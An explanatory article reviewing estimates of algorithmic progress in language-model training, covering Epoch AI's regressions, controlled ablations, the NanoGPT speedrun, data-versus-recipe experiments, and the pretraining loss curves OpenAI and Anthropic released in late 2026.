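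Even the wide interval depends on the equation having the right form. The equation treats all models published on the same date as if their developers had equally good methods, which is clearly false. If developers with better methods tend to have larger budgets, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to compute, and too little if their budgets tend to be smaller. Parker Whitfill, who has worked on the same question, argued that this could bias the rate in either direction. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote for Epoch AI that true growth might be as much as nine times slower and called the criticism potentially devastating.

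Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving in training compute of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving that large in their data. They estimate that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (95% interval 3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Later experiments suggest that the total depends heavily on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its own extrapolated gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that save more compute in larger runs.

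### Many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids the limits of perplexity and of single benchmarks by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The same method now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

They then assumed a simple relation between a model's capability C and its training compute F:

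C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with training compute, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Ho, Denain and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each with four model sizes. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. Once k is fixed, the formula gives b for any model whose training compute is known. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

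Twelve models determine k, and the families disagree. The Llama 2 models alone imply fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues applied several other methods to the same records:

| Method | Annual factor | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
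| k from the Llama families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models at each capability level | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

With the same denominator, reasonable choices of method thus give estimates from under 3 to 20. Some of the differences have known causes. Estimating k from all models together overstates the effect of compute and lowers the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, because the models with the most compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. The models with the highest b at each date improve faster than the most capable ones, because a developer can reach the top of the capability ranking with a large budget and ordinary methods.

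All but the last of these methods assume that gains don't depend on scale. In the formula, a better algorithm raises b, which adds the same amount of capability to small and large runs. If some algorithms raise k instead, the factor by which they reduce compute is larger for bigger runs, and no single annual factor describes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to test whether gains depend on scale, but they had too few strong models at widely different levels of compute.

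### Catching up at 16 or 60 times a year

MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025 using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues trusted least, which draws lines through the models that reached a given score with the least training compute. It took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Each line starts with the first model to reach a score threshold, such as 30 points.

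The slopes vary widely with the threshold. The compute needed to reach 50 points fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 points fell about 30,000-fold a year. The median slope is 16 times a year. MIRI's figure of 60 times a year is a geometric mean of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement. MIRI's overall guess for catch-up progress is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

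Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make such rates easier to believe. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model released about seven and a half months later, did better on the index after about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Capability per training FLOP therefore rose about elevenfold, or roughly 46-fold a year if the pace had continued. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, and running it cost about $38, against $3.40, so capability per inference dollar fell about elevenfold on this test.

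A critic objected that the high figure came from a few wasteful models, naming Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are commonly thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Almost any competent model that follows such a leader will look like a great advance in efficiency. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same band with a much lower estimated training compute, a difference that did not come from a week of research. The critic suggested separate rates for catching up with wasteful leaders and with efficient ones.

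The estimate's author reran the calculation without the two models. The weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. At thresholds of 30, 35 and 40 points, where neither model affects the line, the rates were 17, 26 and 17 times a year. The critic accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but pointed out that the drop from 57 to 44 was large for removing what was probably one influential data point.

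So the objection explains part of the 60 but little of the 16. Other biases remain, and they don't all act in the same direction. Developers do not publish the training compute of many of the strongest models, so those models are missing from the lines. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would make that line less steep. The method also selects the model with the least training compute at each level, so models whose compute is underestimated tend to set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200 times a year because of such errors in the database. Newer models may also score higher partly because their developers tuned them for these benchmarks.

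The two sides' predictions were closer than their argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The author predicted that a year later, the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a nearly thirteenfold reduction, but expected this kind of comparison to overstate real progress in methods.

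Both forecasts are far above the 2024 study's "three times a year", but MIRI's estimate measures something different. It covers catch-up progress after a stronger model exists, so it includes distillation. It also uses benchmark scores, which reflect post-training, while the 2024 study used pretraining loss.

### What counts as training compute

All of these estimates need one compute figure for each model, which usually covers only pretraining. Leaving out post-training made little difference for older models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. That changed around September 2024, when developers learned to scale up the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling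 pretraining compute, and cost far less.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about half a year earlier, but it outperforms GPT-4.5 on many tasks. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, focused on post-training a smaller model because it could not spare the time, data and experiments needed to post-train one as large as GPT-4.5.

Judged by the final training run, this was a large gain in efficiency, but the gain may disappear if the count includes the experiments that made GPT-5 possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These totals cover the whole company, not individual models, but they make it likely that GPT-5 took more compute overall than GPT-4.5. Which count to use depends on whether the question is how much compute it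 takes to copy a known recipe or to discover it.

The error from leaving out post-training also grows over time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, if pretraining stays at $20 million and post-training starts at $2 million, post-training costs as much as pretraining after four months and ten times as much after eight. A study that counted only pretraining would then miss 91% of the total cost and attribute the resulting capability to better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that growth this fast can't last much beyond a year, because post-training would soon take up the whole budget. MIRI's data also mostly exclude post-training, which the author judged to be under 10% of pretraining for the great majority of the models, with Grok 4 as an exception.

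Epoch AI estimated a tenfold gain for reasoning models by comparing each one with the ordinary model it was probably built on. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute it would take to match a reasoning model's score, then divided this by the ordinary model's compute. On graduate-level science questions, o1's score corresponded to about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although o1's extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

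Ho and Berg used Anthropic's models to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and they treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The total gain was again around ten times, with individual results from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, roughly a factor of three each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain counted as algorithmic progress per training FLOP therefore comes from using more compute at inference.

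Ho and Berg acknowledge weak points in the estimate. OpenAI has not confirmed which models its reasoning models started from, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The later GPT models on the curve also had better pretraining methods, so the curve overstates the effect of compute, which probably leads to an underestimate of the gain from reasoning. The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and progress was slight in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken.

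A one-off gain of this kind can look like a steady trend in a short record. A tenfold gain spread over the Rosetta Stone study's nearly three years of data is a factor of about 2.3 a year. Dividing the study's sixfold rate by 2.3 leaves 2.6, close to the 2.8 that the 2024 study found for pretraining alone. The ranges are wide enough that the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that reasoning models could account for most of the difference between the two estimates.

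After weighing these studies in February 2026, Anson Ho estimated progress at around 10 times a year with all training compute included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho found this hard to reconcile with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. A tenfold yearly gain over that period implies a millionfold saving in compute, yet the two models' designs are not very different. Better data may explain part of the discrepancy. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better training data has mattered far more than nearly all recent changes to architecture and training methods, and that analyses based on FLOP miss this. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A count of training FLOP leaves out the money paid to people to write and check that material,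 so the resulting gains are measured as greater efficiency.

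## Controlled training runs: how the gain depends on scale and data

Controlled experiments avoid most of the guesswork that comes with records of past models, because they don't rely on release dates or company budgets. Researchers train an old method and a new one on the same text and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same score. A fair comparison takes dozens or hundreds of training runs, which is expensive, so the published experiments use very small models. People disagree about how far the results carry over to large ones.

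### Testing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the source of the 22,000-fold saving in training compute that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component for an alternative in each experiment and leaving the rest unchanged. They recorded the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions attained.

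| Newer choice | What the component does | Saving over the older choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets how each training step changes the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
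| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Applies a non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the step size during training | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying the savings from individual components overstates the total. When Gundlach's group reverted four components at once, the older transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times predicted from the separate results. They suspect that the parts of each generation work well together, so one old part in a modern model does more harm than a complete old design. The 1.33 figure, which comes from curves fitted to many runs, is uncertain because a direct comparison of individual runs gives 2.7.

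Together, all the changes, including the earlier switch from the LSTM to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. For methods that are hard to test at this size, the group used estimates from other papers: about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better tokenization. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, or a gain of 1.5 times a year over eleven years. Ho and colleagues' total is 290 times larger.

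### Two methods with no single efficiency ratio

Gundlach's group thought the missing factor might appear only in larger runs, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C:

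transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, because its exponent is larger. To find how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, set the two right-hand sides equal and solve:

LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × (transformer compute)^0.388

The power 0.388 is 0.093/0.067 − 1. If the two exponents were the same, it would be zero and the ratio would be the same at every scale. Here each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by about six:

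| Transformer's training compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3,200× |

Every ratio in the table is a correct measure of how much more efficient a transformer is, but the last three rows are extrapolations because the experiments went up to only about 10^17 FLOP. The trend also appears within the measured range, where an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

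The older and newer transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093, so the group treated the changes between them as saving the same proportion of compute at every scale. They found one other gain that depends on scale, the gain from switching Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. They calculated it without training any models, by assuming Hoffmann's formula was correct and working out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice. The waste is a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, and it grows as compute increases.

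At that scale, the total saving since the LSTM is about 3,360-fold, the product of 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for the corrected split, and 2.6 for everything that doesn't depend on scale. This total, equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, replaces the larger ones in earlier versions of the paper. Ho and colleagues' total is still 6.5 times larger, and better data or many minor innovations might explain the gap.

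The 3,360 figure depends on a projection across five orders of magnitude. When the group changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, or 1.8 to 2.6 as annual factors. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, and a better LSTM recipe could narrow the gap between them. The experiments are good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence for its size in a commercial model.

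Because the gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a budget that grows 4.1-fold each time, the historical trend. In the group's extrapolation, the model's efficiency relative to the LSTM improves by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary dense transformer stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. The 63% comes from the model's advantage over the LSTM growing with the budget, without any new invention.

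### Better data against better models

Gundlach's group measured loss on a fixed collection of web text, which mostly hides the effect of better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the recipe for building a model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger scrape that its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

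They trained combinations of recipe and data at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, adjusting the model's size each time to get the best performance for the budget. They could not compare the models by loss because each had trained on different text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by 3.7. The product of these gains is 44 over six years, or 1.9 times a year. But when Patel and Han compared the 2025 recipe and data together against the 2019 pair, they measured a gain of only 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by a factor of about three, much as it did in the ablations.

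This is in tension with their conclusion that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. They base it on a test in which adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. That test used one budget and one run per combination of data and model. It also measured effects on test scores, and effects that add in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute.

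The 12.0 figure also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with general English questions. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. The recipes also may not have been tuned equally well. Patel and Han fitted the learning rates for the older recipes themselves, but for OLMo 2 they used Ai2's published settings, which Ai2 had worked out for models of this size.

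*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) attributes less of the gain to the quality of the text, perhaps a factor of two to four, and much of the rest to better use of data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while later reproductions used each token once. But repetition can't explain much of Patel and Han's result. Training with 10^19 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has enough for that without repeating any. Patel and Han's choice of test is a likelier reason for the difference.

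Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance may be different in large models. A small model has little capacity, so learning from poor pages displaces something useful, while a large model can absorb mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves too few tokens and forces the model to repeat them. Developers make this worse by overtraining, using up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Better recipes probably matter more at scale, because much of that research went into keeping very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that never arise in small runs.

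### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is a public contest to train a language model in the least time. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. They can change the network, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of training text. The contest began from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

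| Date | Record time | Speedup since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9× |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 15× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400× |

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports the latest record. Its method retrieves hints from n-grams, short runs of consecutive tokens, and supplies them to the model. It improved the record sixfold in one step, more than all earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined.

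The contest's annual rate of speedup depends on the chosen starting date. From May 2024 to March 2026, the time fell about 6.6-fold a year. Gundlach treats the starting program as a stand-in for the methods of 2019 and spreads a similar total speedup over seven years, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. The longer period is fairer, because many entrants were applying ideas that already existed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted all 77 records up to March 2026 by origin. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of earlier work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. One record came from switching to a newly released software library, which cut the time by 30%.

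Even the seven-year average gain, measured in time, rises from about 1.8 times a year with the 39.9-second record to about 2.4 times a year with Brunborg's record.

Training time has been a good proxy for FLOP in this contest, at least until recently. Gundlach estimated the FLOP used for each record up to early 2026 and found that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1, partly because Karpathy's program already used the hardware well. Time could be a worse proxy for a record that relies on lookups, since a lookup mostly reads memory and adds little to a FLOP count.

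Counting dollars gives a faster rate. Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, put the cost of training the full-size GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, a model trained with Karpathy's program nanochat for about $73 did slightly better than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. The cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware.

Gundlach tried to remove the hardware effect from an earlier reproduction, which cost $672 in 2024. After accounting for a 10-fold saving from cheaper hardware and a 3-fold saving from less arithmetic, a factor of 2 to 2.5 remains, which Gundlach attributes to better use of the chips. The hardware figure looks too high because it is based on an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, about twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. At the ordinary speed, the hardware gain is about 5.5-fold, and the remaining factor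 roughly doubles. Gundlach warns that the original costs could be wrong by a factor of four.

One branch of the contest measures training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI coding agents worked on this branch for two weeks and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. They used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. Neither the step count nor the time includes the compute used for this research.

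Some of the gains persist at a larger scale. Jordan enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the full-size GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, against $576 for Karpathy's program. That is a 2.5-fold saving, whereas the same version was more than three times faster in the small contest. The two figures use different targets, so the comparison is rough. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at scale, but the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimizer that came out of the contest.

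### Similar rates, different quantities

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that two well-known estimates of training efficiency gains, about threefold and fourfold a year, are misleading for different reasons. He considers one of them, by Ho and colleagues, mostly a product of scale dependence. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. A researcher who compared the two gains would find a tenfold improvement, nearly 40% a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm since 2018.

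Byrnes also criticises a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 put the gain at about four times a year. Seven years at that pace would be a 16,000-fold improvement, and Byrnes doubts even a 3,000-fold one. Double-counting may explain part of the high estimate. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips, but communication delays between them cut utilization from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. Useful compute has doubled, but someone who also counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies the two gets a threefold increase.

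Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the transformer and the corrected split, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes better data, reinforcement learning and methods for handling long texts, which Byrnes counts separately. For nanochat, Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost might break down into factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for data. Without hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year. This breakdown is a guess, which Byrnes offers only as a plausibility check.

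Several readers objected:

- Amodei was describing the current rate, so multiplying it over seven years is unfair. Byrnes changed the wording, but still doubted that progress had become much faster than in 2020, when easier improvements were available.
- Gundlach's group tested only a handful of innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many others. A co-author replied that these came after mid-2023, where the paper's period ends. Byrnes nevertheless raised the estimate for learning algorithms to tenfold, from three- to fivefold in an earlier version.
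- Ho and colleagues' data include many transformers of different sizes and dates, so their method could in principle separate the effect of time from the effect of scale.

The last objection is serious. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a good regression would show no progress, whatever happened to the LSTM. But compute and dates rose together so closely in those records that a regression can't reliably separate their effects in practice. Anson Ho has since largely accepted the point about scale. Ho wrote for Epoch AI that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few methods that work better in larger runs, and that much might come from data quality. Earlier estimates had mostly left out both effects.

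### Beyond the reach of small runs

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B, which is no longer near the frontier, used almost a million times as much. No experiment has tested whether the fitted curves stay straight over that range.

Methods that save memory or keep training stable may show no gain in a small run, because the older method works well there. In a large run, the older method may fail however much compute the developer spends, so no finite efficiency ratio describes the improvement. Small experiments can also overstate gains, because a setting tuned for one model size may be useless at another. Brunborg's hints, for example, may help small models most, since larger ones can learn common word sequences on their own. None of these experiments includes the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

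The same limits affect developers who use small runs to decide what to build. A method that saves little at 10^17 FLOP, or even makes a model worse, could be the best choice at 10^25. Small runs can also hide a method's flaws. Kaplan's split was nearly as good as Hoffmann's at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, and became wasteful only when models grew. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress because developers would stop gaining more from the methods they already have and would find it harder to recognise new ones that help only at scale.

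## Loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Small experiments can't reach the scale of commercial models, and the companies that train those models rarely publish measurements of their runs. But on 22 November 2026, Pachocki released pretraining losses for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with a loss curve for Anthropic's Claude models, along with capability scores. Both companies plotted their results against date and left out training compute. A fall in loss can come from a bigger run, a better method or better data, and a plot against date doesn't separate these causes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures but asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

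### What the loss figures measure

Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, averaged over every token in the test text. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37% for the correct token) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 (47%), and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732 (48%).

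The last two figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article that also lists Anthropic's losses. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model 0.225 in November 2026. These losses are far below OpenAI's best result, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

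One problem is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total error of 200. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, the first model's loss is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes the general point that two models of identical capacity can have very different losses because their vocabularies differ in size.

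A change of tokenizer could also distort comparisons within one company. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, which usually means fewer and longer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 per old token, and OpenAI would have made more progress before 2026 than the curve shows.

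The choice of test text matters too. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code because a model's perplexity on one kind doesn't necessarily predict its perplexity on the others. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI tests on code and that newer models train on more of it, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small.

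Kaplan lists several training choices that raise a model's loss without weakening the finished product, such as reducing the learning rate differently near the end of training or adding a training objective. Kaplan worried that companies could use these choices to get around a limit based on loss, but the same choices would also make a model look less efficient than it is even when nobody intends to mislead.

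### The acceleration in early 2026

OpenAI's losses barely changed for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then fell quickly. In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

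The tokenizer could account for a good part of this ratio. With the 5% correction above, the decline before 2026 would be nearly twice as steep, and the ratio would fall to about four. The tokenizer switch couldn't have caused the break itself, because it happened in 2024.

Anthropic's loss curve bends less than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. The ratio of the two slopes doesn't depend on the units, so it is fairer to compare the companies' ratios than their losses, although Anthropic's ratio rests on three points. METR thinks the difference may partly reflect OpenAI's flat start, since Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026.

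People disagree about what caused the break. The anonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. Around the time of the break, in about March 2026, OpenAI had a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the backlog of research and train one or more larger models with computing capacity it already had.

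gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out of the analysis. The evidence is circumstantial, since it relies on a public remark and outside estimates of training times. It would still change what the curve says about algorithmic progress. Spreading the fall over the whole period from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra gives about 0.057 a year, roughly a third of the rate since February 2026. Some of that fall would also come from larger runs, and so wouldn't be algorithmic progress at all.

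AI systems may have started to speed up the research. The best outside evidence for this comes from Anthropic, though it concerns capability scores instead of loss. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence. Readers can't check this judgement well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

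A simpler explanation of the same scores may be that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, pointed out that the slope of OpenAI's scores had already doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's slope doubled once, in late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Larger models could produce such a jump without any change in the pace of research.

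Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing. That forecast makes it a little harder to believe that AI-made breakthroughs were the main cause of the break in February 2026.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

The acceleration in OpenAI's loss has no counterpart in the capability indexes. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or MCI, METR's own index, which METR describes in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 lists them, show how weakly loss and capability can be linked:

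| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
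| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |

The two companies' scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. But even within each company, a lower loss doesn't always come with a higher score. GPT-4.5, for example, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of capability but doesn't limit the maximum.

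Much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Longer reasoning also raises benchmark scores without lowering the loss, because the loss test requires the model to predict each token of a fixed text immediately, while a benchmark lets it write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity.

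In a note of 5 December, METR researchers used this difference to explain the missing break. They suggested that models also differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, and that the balance between this skill and pretraining has varied over time in OpenAI's models. The capability indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both.

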